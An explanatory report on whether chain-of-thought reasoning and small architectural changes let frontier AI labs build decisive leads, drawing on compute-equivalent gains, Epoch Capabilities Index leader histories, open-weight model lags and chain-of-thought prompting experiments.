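# Do chain-of-thought methods and small architectural changes give AI labs decisive leads?

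## What is a decisive advantage, and how is it measured?

A company has a decisive advantage in artificial intelligence (AI) when its best system can do far more than any rival's and rivals need a long time to match it. The companies that could plausibly hold such a lead are the frontier labs, whose best models are at or near the highest capability available at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and generate new text in response to a request.

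Some forecasters expect a single clever method to put one lab far ahead of the rest. Two candidates have already been in use for years: getting language models to reason in written steps, and making small changes to the network's design. Forecasters care whether such methods produce long leads because a lab with a long lead could slow down to test its systems for safety, or could use the time to gain power that no rival or government could check. Short leads are also dangerous. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, points out that when methods are easy to replicate, other labs soon match a breakthrough, and amateurs gain abilities that only the richest labs can afford today.

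### How developers build a language model

Developers build a model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, the training program adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the correct tokens slightly more likely. The average error is the loss, and perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale. In post-training, developers make this predictor useful by showing it examples of good answers or by applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, treats pretraining as the stage that creates a model's abilities and everything afterwards as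 ways of drawing them out, though he concedes that newer techniques make this distinction less clear.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* puts GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, at about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and GPT-4, from March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly 70 times as much. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a standard laptop would need 30 million years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP. At that rate, it would need about 600,000 years to train GPT-4. According to leaked data cited in the same article, OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 90 to 100 days with around 25,000 specialised chips.

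Training compute, C, depends mostly on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) uses the standard approximation C ≈ 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token. Given GPT-3's training compute and its 175 billion parameters, the rule implies that it trained on roughly 290 billion tokens.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that predicts how a model's error falls as training compute, model size or data grows. Ho and colleagues start from a version that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

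L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and E is the part no model can remove, since text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the error from having too small a network, and B/D^β is the error from having too little data. Researchers estimate the constants by training many models of different sizes. Returns diminish in a regular way. If the exponent were 0.3, for example, doubling the network would cut its error term by about 19%, and halving that term would take a network about ten times as large. Steady improvement requires multiplying the resources repeatedly, so researchers also express the value of a better method as a multiple.

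### Prompting, reasoning training and architecture

Talk of an "algorithmic breakthrough" can refer to very different things, which enter at different points in a model's life.

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. Chain-of-thought prompting means asking an existing model for these steps, for instance by adding an instruction to think the problem through. It does not change the network. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) counts no training computation for the method, but about ten times as much computation for producing answers.

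Reasoning training changes the network itself. Developers give the model problems, often in mathematics or programming, where a computer can check the result, and use reinforcement learning to make the chains of thought that lead to correct answers more likely. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first well-known model trained this way. The term "reasoning model" covers more than this training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that heavier reinforcement learning, written reasoning and greater test-time compute (the computation a model uses while answering) all arrived within the same few months. This makes it hard to attribute the improvement in that period to any one of them.

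An architectural change alters the network's structure, such as how its attention mechanism weighs earlier tokens or how normalization rescales the numbers that pass between layers. It does not include changes to the network's size, data or training objective. Developers normally choose the architecture before pretraining, so trying a new one at full scale means paying for a new training run.

A better architecture lowers the pretraining loss that a given amount of compute can reach. Chain-of-thought reasoning does not change that loss, as Pachocki acknowledges, even though it makes models far more capable. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, illustrated this with the company's models in December 2026. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his figures, gives almost identical pretraining losses for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, but scores of 130, 133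 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of a broad capability index. Comparing architecture with reasoning therefore requires a measure that reflects gains from both.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, a term from Davidson and colleagues. It is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to match a new method's improvement without using that method. To estimate it, researchers measure a model's performance with and without the new method at the same training compute. They then work out how much compute the old method would need to reach the better score, and divide that by the compute they actually used. In a toy example from Davidson and colleagues, the improved model performs as well as an ordinary one with five times the training compute, so the gain is 5.

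Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain of the methods in use. A lab that uses 10²⁵ FLOP on methods with a combined gain of 10 has the same effective compute as a lab that uses 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods.

Researchers don't train another frontier model just for this calculation, so published gains are often lower bounds. The survey by Davidson and colleagues includes Toolformer, a small language model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20-fold, by an unknown margin.

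The gain also depends heavily on the test. The same survey reports that InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain above 3,900 at following instructions but no gain on many other language benchmarks. The 3,900 figure is therefore not a general compute multiplier. The gain also counts only training compute, so it leaves out the extra compute when a method needs ten times as much to produce each answer.

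The size of a gain can also depend on scale, so Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) define it as a function of compute, f(C), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older kind of network. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a lax error target and 29 times as much to reach a strict one. The transformer is thus a scale-dependent improvement, meaning its gain grows with training compute, and any single figure for that gain means little without the scale at which it was measured.

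### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Comparing finished models calls for a different measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. The approach in Epoch AI's *Methodology* comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability m, and each benchmark has a difficulty d and a slope s. A statistical fit finds the values that best account for all the known scores, using this relation:

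expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(m − d)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how quickly scores rise from there. On ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, the expected score climbs from 25% to 72% as ECI rises from 140 to 150. On the programming test WeirdML, it climbs only from 39% to 59% over the same range.

The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. The original GPT-4 scores about 126, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *FAQ* likens the index to an IQ test. Only the differences between models' scores are meaningful, and ten points should be an equal step anywhere on the scale. The index inherits the faults of its benchmarks, since developers can tune their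 models to do well on them. It can also underrate a specialised model that excels in its own field.

A lead in index points can be converted roughly into time. The highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a seven-point lead equals around six months of progress at the frontier. But the 90% uncertainty ranges for several leading models of 2026 are about six points wide, or five months of progress, so the index can't reliably detect a lead of a few weeks.

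### From gain to lead time

A method can be very valuable and still give its inventor only a short lead. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, seemed to catch up with o1 within months while using less training compute. Lead time is how long a rival takes to match a model's capability. A simple calculation shows how it depends on the size of the method's gain if nobody copies anything.

Suppose two labs have equal effective compute when one of them finds a method with gain g and keeps it secret. The rival never learns the method, but its own effective compute multiplies by G every year through bigger training runs and other improvements. After t years it has multiplied by G^t, and the rival draws level with the leader's new model when G^t equals g. Hence:

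lead time in years = log(g) / log(G)

The figures below are this report's own calculations from published estimates. Epoch AI found that the training compute of notable AI models grew 4.1 times a year between 2010 and May 2024. Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or nearly a threefold yearly gain in software efficiency. Multiplying 4.1 by 3 gives a yearly growth factor of G = 12.3. At that rate, a tenfold gain equals log(10)/log(12.3) = 0.92 years of growth, or about 11 months, and a 1.5-fold gain equals about two months.

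Both inputs are open to dispute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. Ho's best guess for software progress, including post-training, is around 10x a year, with an 80% range from 2x to 50x. The table shows how much the answer changes with these inputs.

| Gain of the secret method | Compute 4.1×, software 3× a year | Compute 5×, software 10× a year | Compute 4.1× a year, no software progress |
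|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 2 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 10-fold | 11 months | 7 months | 20 months |
| 100-fold | 22 months | 14 months | 39 months |

Because the lead grows with the logarithm of the gain, a hundredfold gain gives only twice the lead of a tenfold one. With G at 12.3, a lab would need about a 12-fold gain to be one year ahead and about a 150-fold gain to be two years ahead. There is no agreed threshold at which a lead becomes decisive.

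The rival takes 11 months to match the leader's current model. By then the leader has a better one, so the rival stays 11 months behind as long as the method remains secret. The gap closes if the rival copies the method. If it works out the method after three months, it can match today's model once it finishes a training run, and it makes little difference whether the gain was 10-fold or 100-fold. A 1.5-fold gain leaves its inventor about two months ahead even if the method stays secret.

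The formula assumes that the labs start level, that the rival grows at a steady rate and that the gain is the same at every scale. A leader with more compute starts further ahead, and a scale-dependent method widens the gap as training runs grow. The formula also assumes that gains multiply, but Gundlach and colleagues found that several improvements together saved less compute than the product of their separate gains. The threefold software figure is probably a little high for this rival, because the field's measured progress includes methods that labs took from one another, and here the rival goes without one. The assumption that both labs grow at the same rate matters most to forecasters. If the leader's better models speed up its own research, its effective compute grows faster than the rival's and the lead lengthens.

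## Has any lab held a large lead for long?

Since early 2023, only OpenAI's GPT-4 has kept a large lead for long. Epoch AI worked out which released model had the highest ECI score on each day from GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023. GPT-4 stayed first for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. OpenAI's o1 had the next-longest stay, at 98 days. The 17 models that took the lead after GPT-4, up to June 2026, stayed first for a median of about seven weeks.

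A model loses first place when any better model comes out. If the new model is from the same lab, the lab keeps its lead. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, The Decoder's news report on these figures, is therefore only partly right to conclude that competition has become much fiercer.

### The record by company

A table Epoch AI compiled in September 2026 gives a release date, an ECI score and usually a 90% uncertainty range for each model since 2023. The top-scoring model changed 17 times, most recently on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. In eight of those changes, one OpenAI model replaced another. In the other nine, first place passed from one company to another, and only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have held it.

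| Company in first place | From | Days | Its leading models | Widest lead over any rival (ECI points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 | 16.5 |
| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus | 0.3 |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2 |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 200 | o1-mini, o1 | 7.5 |
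| Google DeepMind | 31 March 2025 | 16 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 3.4 |
| Google DeepMind | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro | 5.8 |

OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024. Over the 635 days from then until Fable 5 came out, OpenAI was in first place for 596 days and Google DeepMind for 39. These totals depend on when Gemini 2.5 Pro came out. The September table dates it to 31 March 2025, but Epoch AI's earlier analysis gives o1 98 days in first place, which implies 25 March. The earlier date would raise Google DeepMind's total to 45 days. Either way, OpenAI was first about 93% of the time over those 21 months, even though the median stay in first place was seven weeks.

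OpenAI's lead over the best model from any other company was usually small, though, averaging 3.0 points over those 596 days. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, that is about two and a half months of progress. The lead exceeded five points on only 81 days: briefly in September 2024, for five weeks after o1's full release that December, and for another five weeks after GPT-5.5 Pro's release in April 2026. It fell to 0.6 points, or about two weeks of progress, when Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. OpenAI kept first place mostly by releasing a slightly better model before or soon after a rival caught up.

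Days at the top are also a poor measure of lead time, because the count stops when a lab improves on its own model. The same table shows how long another company took to match each leader's score. For GPT-4, this is still 352 days. For the 16 later leaders up to GPT-5.5 Pro, the median is 90 days, nearly twice the median stay at the top. The longest of these 16 leads was o3's, at 216 days, but after 84 days Grok 4 was within 0.2 points of it, a difference too small to notice in use. If a rival within one point counts as a match, the median lead time falls to 47 days.

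### Which changes of leader were real?

In many of the changes at the top, the old and new leaders were statistically tied. Claude 3 Opus took first place from GPT-4, which had held it for a year, with a score of 126.5 against 126.2, and the 90% range for each model is more than six points wide. The ranges of the old and new leaders are completely separate in only two of the 17 changes, when o1-mini overtook Claude 3.5 Sonnet in September 2024 and when o1 overtook o1-mini three months later. o1-mini and o1 were OpenAI's first reasoning models.

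Overlap is a demanding test, since two ranges can overlap slightly even when one model really is better. A looser test counts a change as a tie only if one model's score falls inside the other's range. Four changes pass it: the two above, Gemini 3 Pro's overtaking of GPT-5 Pro in November 2025, and GPT-5.5 Pro's overtaking of GPT-5.4 Pro in April 2026. (Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no ranges of their own, because Epoch AI uses them to fix the scale.)

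A narrow first place on Epoch AI's index can mean little. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported that Epoch AI had Claude Fable 5 ahead of GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 to 160. Epoch AI's own analysis of leads used a version in which GPT-5.5 Pro was ahead by 161.3 to 161.0. By September, Fable 5 was ahead again, by 162.5 to 161.7. Neither model had changed, but Epoch AI periodically refits the index as new benchmarks and models come in, which shifts every score a little.

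These ties make it uncertain who was first in a given month, and Epoch AI notes that several leads would become moderately longer if only significant changes counted. But the index would still have shown a ten-point lead that lasted a year, as it showed GPT-4's lead.

### Why did GPT-4 lead for a year?

GPT-4's lead was large as well as long. The table's 16.5-point gap is with Meta's LLaMA-65B, because LLaMA models were the only rivals with a score on the day GPT-4 came out. Google's PaLM 2-L narrowed the gap to 11.5 points in May 2023, and from August until the following February the closest rival was Anthropic's Claude Instant, 5.1 points behind. The scores for this period are rough. PaLM 2-L's 90% range is 106 to 127, which includes GPT-4's score.

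Slow progress across the field partly explains why the lead lasted so long. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by only 6 points a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a gap of 5.1 points equaled about ten months of progress. At today's 14 points a year, it would equal a little over four. OpenAI wasn't improving quickly either. The GPT-4 Turbo version it announced in November 2023 scored 126.0, no better than the original GPT-4.

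The likeliest reason for the gap itself is training compute. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, and the 6ND rule gives rough figures for rivals whose size and training data are known:

- Meta trained Llama 2-70B, with 70 billion parameters, on 2 trillion tokens. That comes to about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4 had about 25 times as much.
- The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon-180B on 3.5 trillion tokens, or about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. GPT-4 had between five and six times as much.
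- Google published no figures for PaLM 2, but CNBC reported leaked ones in May 2023: 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens. If they are right, Google used about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of GPT-4's total.

The lead-time formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how long advantages of this size last, since it works for compute as well as for secret methods. If a rival's effective compute grows 12.3-fold a year, a threefold advantage lasts about five months, a sixfold one about nine months and a 25-fold one about 15 months. GPT-4's lead of nearly 12 months lies within that range, so compute could account for it without any secret technique.

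Later events fit this explanation. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first rival model to score well above GPT-4, was trained with about 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though it labels this estimate speculative. Anthropic seems to have passed GPT-4 comfortably only once it trained a model with a similar amount of compute.

The case has two weaknesses. Anthropic never published the size of Claude 2 or Claude Instant, so the comparison leaves out GPT-4's closest competitors. And OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, so better technique or data may have contributed to its lead. Compute didn't determine everything: Falcon-180B used more than four times as much training compute as Llama 2-70B and scored about the same. By December 2024, DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, scored seven points above GPT-4 with about a sixth of its training compute. A lab whose only advantage was GPT-4's compute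 would eventually have lost its lead to better methods, even if no rival had matched its spending.

Chain-of-thought reasoning doesn't explain GPT-4's lead, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 before it had released any reasoning model. That lead, the only long one on record, is therefore weak evidence that a single clever method can put a lab far ahead.

### How far behind are open-weight and Chinese models?

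Every company that has led the index keeps its best models closed, so customers can use them only through a service that the developer or its partners control. Other developers release open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and many of the strongest come from China. The time these models take to match the closed ones shows roughly how long only a few companies have a new capability.

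In October 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months, or about 7 ECI points. In May 2026, it put the lag since January at four months, or 8 points. The two measures don't match, since 8 points is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. One reason is that the best closed models improve in jumps. A much better closed model immediately widens the gap in points. The gap in months is usually measured from the date a closed model first reached the open model's score, and a new release doesn't change that date.

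Chinese models have been further behind over the longer run. For each day, Epoch AI measures how long it has been since the best US score was no higher than the current best Chinese score, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months. It was widest, at 14 months, just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4. The gap was never less than four months, and no Chinese model has led the ECI.

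Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who researches language models, used a different index for his December 2026 analysis, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary, describes his method. Raschka takes the date a developer published a model's weights and looks for the earliest closed model with at least the same score. He uses a fixed version of an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, so that later changes to its benchmarks don't distort the comparison.

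Most of the lags he found were between two and six months. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind on release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 175. The shortest lag in the summary is 64 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot. By 3 December 2026 that model's lag had grown to 93 days, because a lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. On that date it scored 337, and the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

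The choice of index can change the measured gap severalfold. Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, from July 2026, was 95 days behind by Raschka's method. The blog post *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put the same model only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. In Moonshot's own announcement, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company chose to publish, but these included no test of cybersecurity, chemistry or biology and little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, early results put Kimi K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old.

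Followers can also look closer than they are if they tune their models to benchmarks whose questions are public. *How far behind are open models?* tested for this with 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The difference suggests that public scores understate the lag, perhaps by as much as half, although the two sets may also test different skills.

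The lag varies by field too. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, was six to seven months behind closed models. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had found a gap of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months in its earlier evaluations. On a test of reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI found a lag of about seven months.

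Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, made another estimate using data on the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives the result as about 4.4 months and notes that Mozilla advocates for open models. The article also reports that Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, so most people who download the model can't run it.

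These estimates put the best open-weight models between two and ten months behind, and four to seven months is a reasonable central range for general ability in 2026. They all measure how long ago the leaders were where the followers are now. A follower could need longer than that to reach today's best model. For Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated both times. Moonshot was about five months behind by the first measure, but on its recent trend it would need nearly nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that April.

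### Who was ahead in late 2026?

The lead on the ECI changed again in the autumn. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place in September with 166, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI gave it a record 174 in that week's newsletter, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra, up from 166 in September. A five-point lead equals about four months of progress at the usual rate. By 17 November, Epoch AI was reporting that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied with Claude Fable 5.2.

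Anthropic's five-point lead over OpenAI's best released model thus lasted about a week. OpenAI could hardly have built GPT-6.2 Astra in response, so the model must already have been well into development when Fable 5.2 came out. Converting points into months shows how much average progress a lead represents, but not when a rival will release its next model.

The order of the leading models also depends on the subject. When GPT-6 Astra took first place, Lee split the index by field in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering, by 167 to 164. In November, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on their benchmark of 206 professional tasks, in fields from chip design to law, but was poor at software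 engineering.

Even the previous leader depends on the index. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, Fable 5.2 took first place on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index from Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, but on the ECI it took the record from an OpenAI model. The three companies were close enough that a different selection of tests could change their order.

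A high ECI score is also weak evidence that a model can replace people. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### Models that the public record leaves out

These figures cover only models that outsiders could test. A lab may have a better model that it hasn't released, as Anthropic did in early 2026. Its employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February, and the company announced the model on 7 April without releasing it to the public. By scaling01's estimate, Mythos Preview would score about 161 on the ECI (range 158 to 166). The best public model in late February, GPT-5.3 Codex, scored about 156. No public model reached 161 until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April.

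OpenAI leads the table above throughout those two months, but Anthropic may have been ahead unless OpenAI had an equally good private model. Anthropic's lead would have been about five points until OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March, and about two and a half points after that. However, the model that Anthropic's staff were using in February may not have been as good as the one the company announced in April. The public record can therefore rule out a large, lasting lead among released models since GPT-4, but not among unreleased ones.

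## How much does chain-of-thought prompting add?

In 2022, prompting a large language model to write out its reasoning could triple its score on school mathematics problems. Outside mathematics and logic, it usually added little. Many newer models write out their reasoning without being told to, so the instruction now adds only a few points.

Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google introduced the method in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). In their example, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 to make lunch and buys 6 more, and the question is how many it has now. When the prompt began with a different problem and only its final answer, the model answered 27. When the prompt also included the steps for solving that sample problem, the same model wrote out steps for the apples, 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer.

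### Why do written steps help?

A transformer produces each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers. If it has to answer immediately, it must do both the subtraction and the addition in one pass through them. If it writes "3" first, that number becomes part of the input to the next pass, and only the addition remains. A reply of 100 tokens allows 100 passes, and each can build on the results of the earlier ones.

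Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds in principle. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model writes before it answers. Leaving out logarithmic factors, they proved that:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

If a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve a problem in about t(n) steps on inputs of length n, then some transformer can solve it by writing t(n) tokens. No transformer can solve a problem with that many tokens if a Turing machine needs much more than t(n)² + n² steps to solve it.

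Transformers that write no intermediate steps cannot solve some surprisingly simple problems on long inputs, assuming some widely believed conjectures in complexity theory. Examples are deciding whether a path connects two points in a network and simulating an arbitrary finite-state machine, a device that reads symbols one by one and updates its state after each. A chain of thought that grows only with the logarithm of the input's length barely helps. If it grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can simulate every finite-state machine. If it can grow as any polynomial of the input's length, transformers can solve exactly the problems in the class P, which are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

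These proofs are about idealised transformers with the best possible parameters. They don't show that training will find those parameters, or that a three-step problem about apples is too hard for a single pass. Experiments are more informative about that. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, limited three open-weight models to replies too short to include steps, usually 32 tokens. The models scored 54 to 68 percentage points lower than with chain-of-thought prompting on two mathematics benchmarks, but at most 4.6 points lower on two multiple-choice tests, mostly of knowledge. Without steps, accuracy also fell as problems needed more sequential operations, while with steps it hardly changed. This is the pattern to expect if the fixed stack of layers is the bottleneck.

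Extra tokens help only if they carry useful intermediate results. Wei and colleagues tested this with LaMDA 137B, a Google model that scored 6.5% with direct answers and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before answering. It scored 6.1% when it gave its reasoning after the answer, so the benefit doesn't come simply from recalling relevant knowledge.

Models may not need to write out a chain of thought to get these gains. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, tested two small models on 25 tasks. The models averaged 46% and 52% accuracy with direct answers, and 69% and 77% with a chain of thought. When they adjusted each network's internal state once, just before it began a short answer, accuracy rose to 85% and 86%. But they built each adjustment from the model's own chain-of-thought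 runs on the same question, so those runs may already have done the step-by-step work. They also needed the correct answer to sort the useful states from the useless ones, so a lab couldn't yet use this method on new problems.

### The experiments of 2022

Wei and colleagues wrote eight sample problems with worked solutions and put them before each test question. They tested five families of models, including some of OpenAI's, without training them further. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take two to eight steps.

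| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (Google) | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM (Google) | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Not disclosed | 19.7 | 63.1 |

With chain-of-thought prompting, the largest PaLM model narrowly beat the previous record of 55% on math word problems, which had required fine-tuning GPT-3 on such problems and training a second model to check its answers. Small models got worse with the method, because they wrote fluent steps that made no sense. Wei and colleagues concluded that it helps only at around 100 billion parameters, but their results don't show such a sharp threshold, since it already tripled PaLM's score at 62 billion.

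The gain also depended on how many steps a problem needed. On one-step problems, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% with or without a chain of thought. On MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, a chain of thought raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

Four months later, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the worked examples weren't necessary. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write its reasoning, and then prompted it again for the final answer. On MultiArith, GPT-3 solved 78.7% of the problems with the added sentence and 17.7% without it. On GSM8K, its score rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Eight worked examples still did better, at 93.0% and 48.7%. The wording mattered a lot. On MultiArith, "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, slightly worse than adding nothing.

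Davidson and colleagues converted the results of Wei and colleagues into compute-equivalent gains. On GSM8K, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM with a chain of thought beat the 540-billion-parameter one without it. Google had trained both on the same number of tokens, so the larger model took about nine times as much compute to train, which makes the gain about 9. This is probably an underestimate, since the smaller model won by 12 points. On the toy task of joining the last letters of words, the gain was above 67. The gain was smaller on other mathematics and commonsense benchmarks, and smaller again on the more recent models they examined.

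### Which tasks benefit?

Early papers on chain-of-thought prompting focused on mathematics, which made the method look more general than it is. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 110 papers from three 2024 conferences, with 1,218 comparisons between chain-of-thought prompting and direct answers. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as following an algorithm, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8.

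"To CoT or not to CoT?" also tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found the same pattern. Chain-of-thought prompting raised scores by as much as 66.9 points on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but by little or nothing on commonsense questions and reading comprehension. On MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the improvement came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's reply.

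Chain-of-thought prompting can even lower scores. On CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life, GPT-3 scored six points lower with Wei's worked examples and about four points lower with Kojima's sentence. In Kurtulush's tests on short programming tasks, a chain of thought raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score by 23 points but lowered the score of a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family by 29.

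Even in mathematics, there were other ways to get much of the benefit. Sprague and colleagues found that a chain of thought helped mainly with carrying out calculations and less with planning them. Models did better still when they translated a problem into formal terms and passed it to a conventional solver program. A lab without chain-of-thought prompting could have made up some of the difference by giving its model a calculator.

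### Why does the prompt add less to newer models?

*The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, Wharton School, 2025) tested eight models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctoral-level science questions. It asked each model every question 25 times per prompt, because models often give different answers to the same question. For the five models without reasoning training, "Think step by step" raised average accuracy by 4.4 to 13.5 percentage points compared with an instruction to answer directly. But some of these models became less reliable. For example, the share of questions that Gemini Pro 1.5 answered correctly all 25 times fell by 17.2 points.

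The three reasoning models gained almost nothing from chain-of-thought prompting. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini improved by 2.9 and 3.1 points, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 3.3 points worse, and replies took 20% to 80% longer. These models reason before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask them to, so the comparison measures the value of the instruction, not of the reasoning.

Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found that worked examples can now reduce a model's accuracy. Mathstral, a 7-billion-parameter model that the French company Mistral trained for mathematics, solved 83.8% of GSM8K problems when given only the question. With worked examples from the benchmark's own training set, it solved at most 74.2%. The researchers suggest that copying the examples' style and format distracts the model from the problem.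 Kojima's sentence still raised the score, but only by 2.3 points.

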